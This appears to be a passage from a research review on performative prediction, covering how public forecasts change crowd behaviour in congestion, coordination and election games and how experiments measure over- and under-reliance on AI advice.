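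Uncertainty in people's beliefs could also explain the drop from 60% to 50% when a forecast became public. Learning that everyone else can see the forecast may widen the range of outcomes a person finds plausible without shifting its center. That would push choices towards an even split even if nobody worked out what the others would do. Kayongo and colleagues' choice data can't distinguish this from people deliberately anticipating others, although the written strategies show that at least some did.

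We can test these explanations by checking whether the same people go against the forecast every time. In Ezaki and colleagues' all-human groups, they largely did. How often a person took the road that had been less crowded the day before was strongly correlated between the first and second halves of the session (0.73 with travel times on the screen, and 0.81 with the tip and warning). Some people nearly always took that road and others nearly always avoided it, though the average was 51%. These differences would not be so stable if everyone's beliefs were drawn afresh each round from the same wide range. But the players repeated one game for 40 rounds and saw the results, so some may have developed habits that wouldn't affect a single choice.

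The warning that other drivers might follow the tip did not make second-guessing more common either. Of the 119 people who saw it and answered the questionnaire, 47 said they usually took the other road because they expected people to switch, compared with 62 of the 118 who saw only travel times. The two messages also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that the warning reduced second-guessing. People who already know that everyone gets the same report may learn little from such a warning.

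### A forecast that comes true

Kayongo and colleagues found that displaying the Nash equilibrium, as a designer might do to allow for the crowd's reaction, doesn't produce an accurate forecast. When the public screen showed a share close to the equilibrium of 2/9, roughly half of the participants went to A, so B paid about twice as much as A.

They looked instead for the visualization equilibrium. If V(p) is the chart that displays a predicted share p, and σ(V) is the share of people who go to A after seeing that chart, this is a share p\* for which

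p\* = σ(V(p\*)).

Mathematicians call this a fixed point, because putting p\* into the process returns p\*. Kayongo and colleagues fitted a straight line to the observed shares in the public block and found where it crossed the diagonal. The fixed point was 0.34 for static bars (0.32 to 0.36) and 0.35 for animated ones (0.33 to 0.37). Participants had seen forecasts of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, so both estimates fall within the range shown.

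| | Share at A | A pays | B pays | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.22 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Visualization equilibrium, static | 0.34 | 29.8 | 40.4 | 36.8 |
| Visualization equilibrium, animated | 0.35 | 29.5 | 41.0 | 37.0 |
| Highest average payoff | 0.44 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 37.8 |
| Everyone flips a coin | 0.50 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 37.5 |

An average of 36.8 is more than three quarters of the way from the Nash equilibrium to the best possible result. Kayongo and colleagues describe the players as less selfish at this point, but the data contain no evidence that they were trying to help each other. A crowd that ignored the screen and flipped coins would have earned more. In this game the best share is closer to one half than the Nash equilibrium is, so anything that makes people choose more randomly tends to raise the average payoff. Kayongo and colleagues acknowledge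 this and recommend trying other games. If the best share were further from one half than the Nash equilibrium, the same hesitation would reduce the average payoff.

Even when a forecast that 34% of people will go to A comes true, those people have made the wrong choice. The forecast correctly shows that B will earn 10.6 points more than A, so each of them would gain by choosing B. If they learned to do so, the share at A would fall and the forecast would no longer be right. The designer would then have to find a new fixed point, which would be closer to 2/9 as people made fewer mistakes. An accurate public forecast leaves nobody with a reason to move only when people respond to it without error.

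People who went against the forecast did well when it showed 0.15 or 0.20, and so favored A. The share that went to A was then close to 0.44, and at that share B is worth 20 points more. When the forecast was 0.40 or 0.50, the share at A was closest to 2/9, where the choice hardly matters. For forecasts between 0.20 and 0.40, B was still the better choice, and the forecast favored it. A participant in the public block could therefore have done well by going to B every time without looking at the forecast.

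### What a designer would have to know

In performative prediction, a forecast at the fixed point is stable, meaning no other forecast would fit the resulting outcomes better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a designer collects there never contradict the forecast. Another forecast might still do better once people had reacted to it, but the designer would have to try it to find out.

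The direct way to find a fixed point is to measure how the crowd responds to many different forecasts, as Kayongo and colleagues did with nine. This is awkward outside a laboratory, because a city has only one crowd each morning and the weather changes from day to day. Showing different forecasts to different people doesn't solve the problem, since the whole crowd would no longer see the same forecast.

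Most companies take a simpler approach and retrain the model on recent data, then display the new forecast. Whether this works depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. Under the invented rule from earlier, the share at A is 0.6 minus half the displayed share, so a forecast of 0.10 produces 0.55. Displaying 0.55 then produces 0.325, and the next results are about 0.44, 0.38 and 0.41, which approach the fixed point of 0.40. If people react three times as strongly, so that the share is 1 minus 1.5 times the forecast, the fixed point is still 0.40. But a forecast of 0.35 then produces 0.475, followed by about 0.29 and 0.57, and each result is further from 0.40 than the one before.

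Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the general condition, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved. For a forecast of a single number, judged by its squared error, any change in the forecast must change the outcome by a smaller amount. A designer who relies on retraining therefore needs at least a rough idea of how strongly the crowd responds to the forecast. The crowd that always goes where the screen points fails the condition badly and would swing between the two locations forever.

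*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster who chooses the forecast partly at random needs neither this condition nor the assumption that people's reactions have no jumps. An algorithm can learn such a forecast from observed outcomes alone, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the error.

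But Perdomo also shows that a forecast can pass very demanding tests of this kind and still be useless. For example, suppose the crowd always follows the screen, which shows 22.1% on about 22% of days, chosen at random, and 22.3% on the rest. When it shows 22.1%, A looks slightly better and everyone goes there. When it shows 22.3%, everyone goes to B. Over a year, both the forecast and the share at A average about 22%, so the forecast looks accurate. Yet it is wrong by at least 22 percentage points every day, and the average payoff is about 18, far below the 33.3 of the Nash equilibrium.

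The way forecasters are paid can also discourage them from reporting a fixed point. A proper scoring rule pays forecasters the most for stating what they really believe, provided their forecasts don't influence events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that when forecasts do influence events, the best-paying forecast is almost never a fixed point.

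The gentler of the two invented rules shows why. Suppose the forecaster states the chance that a randomly chosen visitor will go to A and is penalized by the squared error. At the fixed point of 0.40, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the forecaster instead states 0.425, 38.75% of visitors go to A. The forecast is now slightly wrong, but the expected loss falls to about 0.2388 because each visitor's choice is a little easier to predict. The forecaster makes this small gain by influencing where visitors go.

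People's responses to a prediction can change with experience, so a designer who has found the fixed point has to keep checking it. In the laboratory study *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, giving everyone information about congestion made outcomes less efficient at first, but in the long run people adjusted and the information helped.

The response also depends on who else is in the group. Ezaki and colleagues also tested groups in which people shared the roads with AI agents that almost always avoided the road named in the tip. In groups of 5 people and 15 agents, the people took that road 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% of the time in the last ten. In all-human groups, people took it about half of the time, so a forecast based on those groups would have been far too low.

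*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that a route-planning company measure the share of drivers in a sample who changed their route because of its prediction. The company can then use that share to put an upper limit on how wrong its model could be for the whole region. Counting these drivers takes care, because a driver who changed route after seeing the prediction might have done so anyway.

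*Dissecting Performative Prediction* advises against adjusting election forecasts for how voters will react to them, even if this made the forecasts more accurate. It argues that outsiders should be able to audit an election forecast, which is easier if the forecast is simple, and that forecasters should not try to manipulate voters.

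## Whether people gain by matching others or by avoiding them

The best evidence for showing a single clear number comes from inflation experiments, where participants gained by matching the forecasts of the rest of their group. Most of the evidence on second-guessing comes from studies of roads, taxi districts and the two-location game, where people gained by going where others did not. Researchers may therefore disagree about how to display a forecast partly because they studied games with different incentives.

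### How many people can follow a forecast before it fails

In the two-location game, A pays 40 − 30p and B pays 20 + 60p, where p is the share of the crowd at A. If the screen shows p = 0.10, a share f goes to A because of it, and the rest keep to their habits, then

p = 0.10 + 0.90f.

A is the better choice only while p is below 2/9, so people gain by acting on the forecast only while f, the share who do so, is below about 14%.

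The crowd as a whole keeps gaining for longer. The average payoff peaks at p = 4/9, when about 38% of people follow the screen. It stays above 27.1 points, the average without a screen, until about 77% follow. What happens when one follower goes back to old habits depends on how many others are following:

| Share who follow | Share at A | The person who stops | The crowd's average |
|---|---|---|---|
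| Below 14% | Below 0.22 | Loses | Falls |
| 14% to 38% | 0.22 to 0.44 | Gains | Falls |
| Above 38% | Above 0.44 | Gains | Rises |

If nearly everyone would otherwise follow the displayed prediction, some second-guessing helps both the people who do it and the group as a whole. If only 14% to 38% would follow it, second-guessing still helps the people who do it but lowers the group's average result. Below 14%, it makes both worse off.

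The benefits are very uneven, though. At the peak, followers average 26.7 points, slightly less than the 27.1 they would have averaged without a screen. People who ignore the screen average 44.7.

This becomes a matching game if the payoff is 80p at A and 80(1 − p) at B, as with bars that people enjoy more when they are full. The same forecast of 10% at A now favors B, and B remains the better choice however many people follow the forecast. The average payoff rises from 65.6 when nobody follows it to 80 when everyone does.

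Here is the earlier example, in which showing the uncertainty cuts the share of followers from 80% to 40%, for both games:

| Average payoff | 80% follow | 40% follow |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding game | 25.1 | 37.8 |
| Matching game | 76.9 | 71.0 |

The same change in behavior has opposite effects on people who gain by matching others and people who gain by avoiding them, helping one group and harming the other. If an experiment measured only how many people followed the forecast, a designer could not use it to decide whether to show the uncertainty.

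A clear number can also lead people to settle on the worse option. If A were the nicer bar and paid 100p, B would still look better in the forecast, because hardly anyone goes to A. Everyone would follow the forecast to B and earn 80, when they could all have gone to A and earned 100.

### Giving people different advice

In an avoiding game, a designer can show different people different things. Lu (2025), in *Persuade or Price?*, tested private advice on groups of five who chose between two boxes. Box A paid either 30 or 10 points, with equal chances, and the players did not know which. Box B paid each person who chose it 30 − 5X points, where X was the number of people who chose it. When A paid 30, nobody should have chosen B. When A paid 10, the group earned the most if two people chose B.

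After ten rounds without help, 85 participants played ten more with computer advice based on what A would actually pay. If A paid 30, the computer advised all five players to choose A. If A paid 10, it advised two randomly chosen players to choose B and the other three to choose A.

People followed the advice about 75% of the time. In rounds when A paid 30, the average number at B fell from 1.90 to 1.28, which was an improvement. In rounds when A paid 10, it rose from 1.73 to 2.49, past the ideal of two, mainly because 29% of those told to choose A went to B anyway.

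Lu describes these people as sophisticated gamblers who hoped that others would follow the advice and leave B uncrowded. The gamble was a poor one. A person told to choose A could expect 22.5 points there, because that advice made it more likely that A was worth 30. B was worth only about 18, given how the others actually behaved. Overcrowding B reduced the group's total only slightly, since the group earns 70 points with two people at B and 65 with three.

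This second-guessing resembles what people do with a shared forecast, but here each person got different advice, which told them what to do. The experiment shows that private advice can also fail in an avoiding game, but not whether it works better than a public forecast.

### When a group gives a public forecast too much weight

Matching games have their own form of excess. In Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, each member of a large crowd chooses a number. They lose points for missing the true value of something, such as the state of the economy, and for being far from the numbers that others choose. If r, between 0 and 1, is the importance of matching others, a person's best choice is

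(1 − r) × their estimate of the true value + r × their estimate of the average choice.

Everyone sees the same public forecast, and each person also has a private estimate. Let the forecast have precision α and the private estimates precision β (1 divided by the error variance). As in the belief-updating model, a person who cared only about the truth would give the forecast a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium, people give it more:

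α/(α + β(1 − r)).

They do so because the forecast contains information about the true value and because everyone knows that the others have seen it too.

This can do harm. Suppose, for example, that private estimates have an error variance of 1, the forecast is less accurate, with an error variance of 4, and r is 0.75. Morris and Shin judge the result by how far people's choices are from the truth, because in their model one person's gain from being close to the crowd is another's loss.

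| | Weight on the forecast | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best weight for accuracy | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Equilibrium | 0.50 | 1.25 |

The forecast contains real information that could improve people's choices, but publishing it leaves them further from the truth. This is not over-reliance, because each person's choice is a best response. Anyone who gave the forecast less weight would lose more by straying from the crowd than they gained in accuracy.

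Morris and Shin give the example of Australia, which switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones seemed to be making financial prices too volatile.

The main objection is that the harm requires an unusually poor forecast. In this model, making the forecast more precise lowers welfare only if

α/β < (1 − r)(2r − 1),

and the right-hand side is never more than 1/8. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, recount that Lars Svensson made this kind of objection in 2006. Public information would have to be less precise than private information, whereas the US Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts have had smaller errors than commercial ones. Morris, Shin and a colleague replied that a public forecast could do harm even if it was the more precise of the two, provided the errors were correlated.

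The answer also depends on whether one compares the forecast with a more precise one or with no forecast at all. In the example, the forecast is a quarter as precise as the private estimates, so improving it would help, but publishing nothing would be better still. When r is 0.75, publishing nothing is better than publishing any forecast less than half as precise as the private estimates.

Another objection is that matching others may be valuable in itself. Colleagues who come to the office on the same day all benefit, whereas traders who guess what other traders will guess may gain only at each other's expense. Cornand and Heinemann report that when Michael Woodford changed the model to make coordination socially valuable, more precise public information always raised welfare.

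### How much weight people give it in the laboratory

Cornand and Heinemann tested the theory on 288 people, mostly students in Strasbourg, in 2008 and 2009. They paired participants at random and drew a true value between 50 and 450 for each pair. Both partners saw the same public number, and each also saw a private one. All the numbers were within 10 of the true value and equally reliable, so someone who cared only about estimating that value would weight the public and private numbers equally.

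The theories make different predictions as matching becomes more important. A level-1 player here overlooks that the public number is a better guide to what the partner knows, and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player.

| Importance of matching (r) | Level-1 weight | Level-2 weight | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
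| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

When only the truth counted, people gave the two numbers equal weight. When matching counted too, they gave the public number more than half of the weight but less than in equilibrium, and on average they were closer to level-2. Even when only matching counted, they did not ignore their private numbers. Two partners who both chose the public number would have matched perfectly, so using the private ones could only pull them apart. (In that version any shared rule is an equilibrium, and the 1.00 in the table is the value that the others approach as r rises.)

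In the published version, *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games*, Cornand and Heinemann (2013) interpret the shortfall as a sign that people underestimate how much the public number reveals about others' beliefs. But the payoffs gave people little reason to work out the difference between the level-2 and equilibrium weights. With r at 0.50, a player whose partner used the equilibrium weight would lose less than a quarter of a point out of 200 by using the level-2 weight instead.

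This shortfall could protect a group from a poor forecast. In the example with a forecast variance of 4, level-2 players would give the forecast a weight of 0.32. Their average squared miss would be 0.87, below the 1.00 they would get without a forecast. Cornand and Heinemann show that for level-2 players, more precise public information always raises welfare in Morris and Shin's game. As with second-guessing in the two-location game, the group does better because its members don't all respond as strongly as they might.

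A later experiment, *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, also let people choose how much attention to pay to each source. Wanting to match others made people pay more attention to public information and give it more weight, but both effects were smaller than the theory predicted.

None of this directly supports showing a forecast's uncertainty. The people in Morris and Shin's model already know exactly how precise the forecast is, so they would learn nothing from an uncertainty band. Real readers often don't know, and some of McMahon and colleagues' participants seem to have taken a forecast shown as a single number to be more precise than it was. Readers who make this mistake will give the forecast too much weight, on top of any excess weight they give it because they want to match others. A band might correct the overweighting caused by the mistake without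 changing the rest.

### Elections, where both motives may be present

A vote can change the result only if the race is close. Each extra vote for the candidate who is ahead widens the lead, so that candidate's other supporters have less reason to vote, as in an avoiding game. Until the race is level, extra votes for the candidate who is behind narrow the gap and give that candidate's other supporters more reason to vote, much like in a matching game.

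A forecast can make the same race look close or hopeless, depending on its format. A candidate with 55% of the expected vote may have an 87% chance of winning. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race as a vote share, a chance of winning, or both. These are the average answers, with 95% intervals, when the forecast favored a candidate who shared the participant's views:

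| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they stated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% (55.3 to 57.6) | 59.6% (58.1 to 61.0) |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% (63.0 to 66.2) | 69.9% (67.9 to 71.9) |

People who saw the chance of winning expected something close to a landslide. Across all the forecasts, they were more certain who would win, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Among those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% mistook it for the vote share and gave almost the same number for the expected vote share.

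Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points, and it had no effect on their answers. A small note about uncertainty may therefore do little to change how people read a forecast, though a more prominent display could still have an effect.

The two formats implied different levels of uncertainty. If the margin of error is taken at face value, a candidate at 55% with a 2-point margin is almost certain to win, while an 87% chance of winning implies that the estimated vote share is typically off by more than 4 points. Real polls miss by more than their stated margins, but participants could not know how much extra error the researchers had allowed for.

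The forecaster Nate Silver objected that people in this experiment were underconfident, not overconfident. He was right about the chance of winning, which both groups put well below 87%, but Westwood and colleagues were right that the same forecast made people expect too large a margin. The effect on turnout depends on which of these beliefs people act on. We can't tell from the survey, because about 93% of participants said they would vote whichever forecast they saw.

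### A game in which voting costs money

Westwood and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which voting cost $1 and raised the team's chance of winning. The 1,171 participants played five rounds each, on a randomly assigned team. Each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a forecast of both the vote share and the chance of winning. The researchers drew both numbers at random, with the same team ahead on each.

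People voted less when the chance of winning was further from 50%. A chance 20 points from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (1.8 to 5.1), and a chance 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2). Whether the player's team was ahead or behind made no clear difference.

The researchers detected no effect of the vote share, but this is weak evidence that it matters less than the chance of winning. For each point away from 50%, the estimated drop in voting was 0.17 percentage points for the chance of winning and 0.13 for the vote share. The vote share was never more than 10 points from even, so its effect was much harder to measure. At 10 points from even, the plausible range runs from a drop in voting of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. In real forecasts, chances of winning are much further from 50% than vote shares are, so they may still discourage more people in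 practice. Because players saw both numbers together, the game can't show what would happen if a website replaced one with the other.

Players did not seem to be calculating whether their vote would matter. The difference between winning and losing was $4, so a $1 vote was worth buying only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result, which is very unlikely in a large group. In a follow-up with 238 people, telling them that their group had roughly 32 members or roughly 512 made no detectable difference. Westwood and colleagues conclude that people rely on a general sense of whether their vote might count.

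If so, the experiment shows how people react to a forecast but gives little evidence about whether they expect others to react to it. Its payoffs are also a poor guide to what is good for a democracy. If the teams were the same size, one team's winnings equaled the other's losses, so each vote only reduced the total by $1. Judged by total payoffs, the best forecast would have been one that led nobody to vote.

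Urminsky and Shen confirmed that showing people a candidate's chance of winning makes them expect a more decisive result, but found no statistically reliable effect on whether they intended to vote. The studies that asked about intentions to vote had 854 participants in total, so they could have missed an effect large enough to matter in a close election.

In *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues tested four displays of real forecasts of state governor elections during the 2022 US midterms. One showed possible results as a single pile of dots, one as two piles, and one as two shaded ranges. The fourth was an animation of balls falling through a board of pegs. Of the 1,327 people in the first wave, 1,020 later saw a forecast before election day.

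When the forecast favored a Republican, people who saw the two ranges rated their intention to vote 0.78 points higher on a 7-point scale than those who saw the single pile of dots (0.31 to 1.30). But everyone had seen a forecast before answering, so we can't tell whether any of the displays raised or lowered turnout compared with showing none. The sample was also unusually interested in politics. About 77% of those who returned after the election said they had voted, compared with 46% of the public.

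Participants described both motives in their written comments about voting in an election. About 9% said seeing their candidate ahead could discourage voting, and 7% said it could encourage voting. When their candidate was behind, 6% said the forecast could discourage voting and 9% said it could encourage voting. Another 29% said they would vote anyway or decide for other reasons. If these comments reflect what people do, a forecast could have a small average effect on turnout even though it changes many individual decisions.

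### How people feel about depending on others

People may also approach the two kinds of game with different expectations. Bruttel and colleagues tested this with 228 people in Berlin in 2021, using the matching game (the stag hunt) and the avoiding game (the market-entry game) described earlier. Participants chose an action and estimated how likely others were to choose each one. They also stated the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of playing. The researchers compared these amounts with those the same people would accept in place of lotteries with the same prizes and known odds.

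Bruttel and colleagues call someone pessimistic if, for example, they think there is a 70% chance that the other player will choose in their favor but value the game like a lottery with a 60% chance of winning. By this measure, the median participant was pessimistic by about 6 percentage points in the matching game and optimistic by about 21 in the avoiding game. The researchers found no general dislike of depending on other people beyond this.

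These figures exclude 102 participants whose answers were inconsistent, for example those who asked for less money to give up their preferred action than the other one. With nearly everyone included, the median was about 13 points of pessimism in the matching game and 10 points of optimism in the avoiding game, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

Bruttel and colleagues review earlier experiments with mixed results on whether people dislike strategic uncertainty. In Greiner's experiment, people paid a lot to avoid depending on a partner, even when they thought the partner would probably treat them well. In Ivanov's, 32% of participants liked strategic uncertainty and 22% disliked it.

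Games that reward avoiding others, such as entry games, also seem harder to think about. Chierchia and colleagues offered people a choice between a safe amount and an option whose payoff depended on others' choices, and gradually raised the safe amount. In stag hunts, which reward matching, most people switched to the safe amount once and stayed with it. In entry games, many switched back and forth, perhaps because they were trying to think one step further than the others and each extra step reverses the best choice.

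If these attitudes carry over to shared forecasts, people in a matching game may hesitate because they doubt that others will follow the forecast, and a clear number could reassure them. In an avoiding game, people may go to the favored place because they are too hopeful that others will stay away. They would then need a warning about what others might do, and an uncertainty band around the forecast doesn't provide one. This is a guess, because Bruttel and colleagues' participants saw no forecast.

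### What a direct test would need

To test whether the type of game explains the disagreement, researchers would have to vary both the display and the game in the same experiment. Participants would see the same forecast, with or without its uncertainty, and play either a matching game or an avoiding game. Both games would need the same number of players, the same stakes and the same advantage for the favored option at the displayed forecast. Otherwise, behavior could differ because one game is easier.

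The researchers should measure both how many people follow the forecast and how much the group earns. If showing the uncertainty makes equally many people stop following the forecast in both games, people are probably just trusting it less, and the type of game determines only whether that helps. If the effect differs between the games, people are probably thinking about how others will react. Asking participants what they expect others to do would help check this.

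Lu describes two related experiments. Ziegler compared public and private messages in games that reward matching others and in games that reward avoiding them, and Qiao and Noussair varied the share of drivers who had a traffic app. But Ziegler's messages came from a sender with its own interests, and neither experiment, as Lu describes them, compared a forecast with and without its uncertainty.

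A direct test would also need many participants. Suppose each person makes one choice, about half follow the forecast, and the effect of showing uncertainty differs by 10 percentage points between the two games. Researchers would then need roughly 780 people in each of the four conditions, more than 3,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Having each person choose repeatedly would reduce the number, but people who learn from each other's choices in a group no longer provide independent evidence.

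## How to tell over-reliance from under-reliance

Researchers often judge whether people rely on a forecast too much or too little by counting how many follow it. The usual scheme treats accepting a wrong recommendation as over-reliance and rejecting a correct one as under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this scheme in 10 of the 22 studies of AI-assisted decisions they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. In another 10, researchers also considered what people thought before they saw the advice, measuring how often those who were wrong at first switched to correct advice and how often those who were right at first resisted wrong advice.

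The remaining two studies looked at how strongly advice shifted people's answers in either direction. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), this approach counts even a switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one as over-reliance, though of a "beneficial" kind. Under the usual scheme, the same switch is appropriate, so over-reliance rates from different studies may not be comparable.

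### Why agreement is a poor measure

All of these approaches grade a choice by whether the advice turned out to be right, so luck can affect the grade. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of someone who reads a weather forecast and takes an umbrella on a day when no rain falls. That was still the right decision if the forecast chance of rain was high enough to justify carrying one. They argue that researchers should compare each choice with the best one a person could have worked out from the information provided. If the researchers left out something essential, such as how they would score the answers, they can't call the choice biased. Of 39 recent studies that found fault with people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

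Agreement is even harder to interpret when the prediction changes the outcome. In the two-location game, A pays 40 − 30p and B pays 20 + 60p, where p is the share of the crowd at A. Suppose the forecast is 10% at A, which favors going there, and people who don't follow it keep to their habits, with 10% of them at A. A is then the better location only if fewer than about 14% of people follow the forecast. If 10% follow it, A is still better, and the usual scheme counts the 81% at B as under-reliant. If 20% follow it, B is better, and the scheme counts the 28% at A as over-reliant. No crowd could get a perfect score, because a correct recommendation would become wrong if everyone followed it.

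Full agreement can also be a mistake when an advisor has allowed for how people will use the advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies an advisor whose clients may also consult their own AI assistant. Suppose the right answer is 100, the assistant will suggest 120, and the client will average the assistant's suggestion with the advisor's. The advisor should then recommend 80, and a client who followed that advice exactly would be 20 too low. In a forecasting experiment with 69 people, a simple adjustment of this kind reduced average errors but did not remove them, perhaps because people also gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess.

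### Comparing people with an ideal user

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, score people by what they earn. They compare a person's average payoff with the payoffs of two imaginary users who always choose the action with the highest expected payoff. One of them sees the display, and this user's payoff is the rational benchmark. The other sees no display but knows how often each situation comes up, and this user's payoff is the rational baseline. The difference between the two is the value of the information in the display. A person's score is then

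(person's payoff − baseline) / (benchmark − baseline).

A score of 1 means the person used the display perfectly, and a score of 0 means they could have earned as much without it.

Their example is a choice about salting a parking lot, much like the town council's. The forecast low is always 5°C, but the standard deviation of the error is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, each equally often, so the chance of a freeze is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%. Salting when it doesn't freeze loses 10 points, and failing to salt when it does loses 100, so salting is worthwhile when the chance of a freeze is above about 9%. Without a display, the ideal user knows only that the average chance is 8%, so they never salt and lose 7.96 points on average. With a display of the standard deviation, the ideal user salts when it is 4 or 5 degrees and loses 5.69 points on average. The display therefore reduces the ideal user's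 average loss by 2.27 points, and a real person who lost 6.8 points on average would have achieved about half of that reduction. Displaying only the forecast low would not help here, because it would show 5°C every night.

A high payoff is weak evidence that people used a display if they could have earned nearly as much without it. In an experiment on bus arrival times, Fernandes and colleagues reported that with one of their charts, half of people's decisions earned more than 95% of the best possible payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that an ideal passenger who ignored the screen and always left at the same time would have averaged between 90% and 96%, depending on the scenario.

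The same comparison works for a forecast that others can see, as long as the ideal user takes their reactions into account. Suppose the screen in the two-location game forecasts 10% at A on half of the days and 40% on the other half. If only one person sees it, both forecasts come true. If everyone sees it, 40% of the others follow it and the rest keep to their habits, the actual shares at A are 46% and 24%. These are one person's average payoffs:

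| | Private forecast | Public forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the screen | 40.5 | 30.3 |
| Ideal user without the screen | 35.0 | 41.0 |
| Ideal user with the screen | 40.5 | 41.0 |

A person who always follows the screen agrees with it 100% of the time, whether the forecast is private or public. When the forecast is private, this is perfect use of the display. When it is public, B is the better choice every day, so the screen adds nothing to an ideal user's payoff, and following it lowers the payoff by about 11 points a day.

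This ideal user knows that 40% of the others follow the screen. Participants who don't know this can't work out the best choice. An experimenter could measure how much they lose as a result, but could not call them biased by Hullman, Kale and Hartline's standard. Zhang and colleagues came closer to meeting this standard in their taxi game because they told participants how many other drivers would consult the display.

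### Relying at the wrong rate or in the wrong cases

Because a low score doesn't show what went wrong, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the loss into two parts. It defines a person's reliance level as how often they choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of an ideal user, who chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right in each case. A person over-relies if their level is higher than this and under-relies if it is lower.

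Reliance loss is the loss an ideal user would still have if they had to follow the AI as often as the person did. Discrimination loss is the rest of the person's loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

For example, suppose a birdwatcher and an AI have to tell two species apart in photographs, and they disagree about 100 of them. In the 60 sharp photographs, the AI is right 80% of the time. In the 40 blurred ones, it is right only 30% of the time. These are the expected results for different ways of using the AI (the numbers are invented):

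| When the birdwatcher follows the AI | Times followed | Correct | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On all sharp photographs only | 60 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| On 60 photographs at random | 60 | 52 | 0 | 24 |
| On all sharp and half of the blurred ones | 80 | 68 | 8 | 0 |
| On 80 photographs at random | 80 | 56 | 8 | 12 |

The birdwatcher who follows the AI on 60 random photographs follows it exactly the right number of times but gets the worst result in the table. Copying the AI every time would give 60 correct answers. Even the ideal user accepts 12 wrong answers on sharp photographs and rejects 12 correct ones on blurred photographs. These would count as over-reliance and under-reliance under the usual scheme, although nobody could have avoided them with the information available.

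A designer may need to respond differently when people follow an AI too often than when they follow it on the wrong questions. Bansal and colleagues tested AI advice on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and agreed that people followed the AI more often than an ideal user would, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have made little difference, because people needed help seeing which answers to doubt.

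Because every question was different, the main analysis in effect treated the ideal user as knowing in advance which answers would be right. This overestimates the ideal user's payoff and so exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which avoids the problem, and reached the same conclusions.

When a forecast is public, discrimination includes recognizing the days when too many other people will follow it. A driver who goes to the district the forecast highlights on a random half of days may have the right reliance level but still arrive on crowded days.

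### When the advice is wrong

In several AI-advice experiments published in 2026, people accepted a lot of wrong advice. None of these experiments involved other players, so wrong advice stayed wrong no matter how many people followed it.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI, a language model, nearly always got wrong. When no money was at stake, people without the AI answered correctly 27.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% for people with access to it. In one experiment, access to the AI cut the share of questions people declined from 44% to 3%. In another, it raised their average confidence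 from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

Paying people for accuracy helped a little. When the researchers paid 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, people asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. On these averages, a person with the AI would lose about 38 cents over the six questions and a person without it about 8 cents, so both would have done better to decline every question.

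By the standard of expected payoff, people clearly over-relied on the AI. It is less certain that they reasoned badly, because they had no obvious way of knowing that the AI was unusually bad at these questions. If it had been as accurate as they probably expected, following it would have been sensible.

The AI was more useful in Mishra, Holstein and colleagues' *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. Its advice was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw its separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

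| What people saw | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

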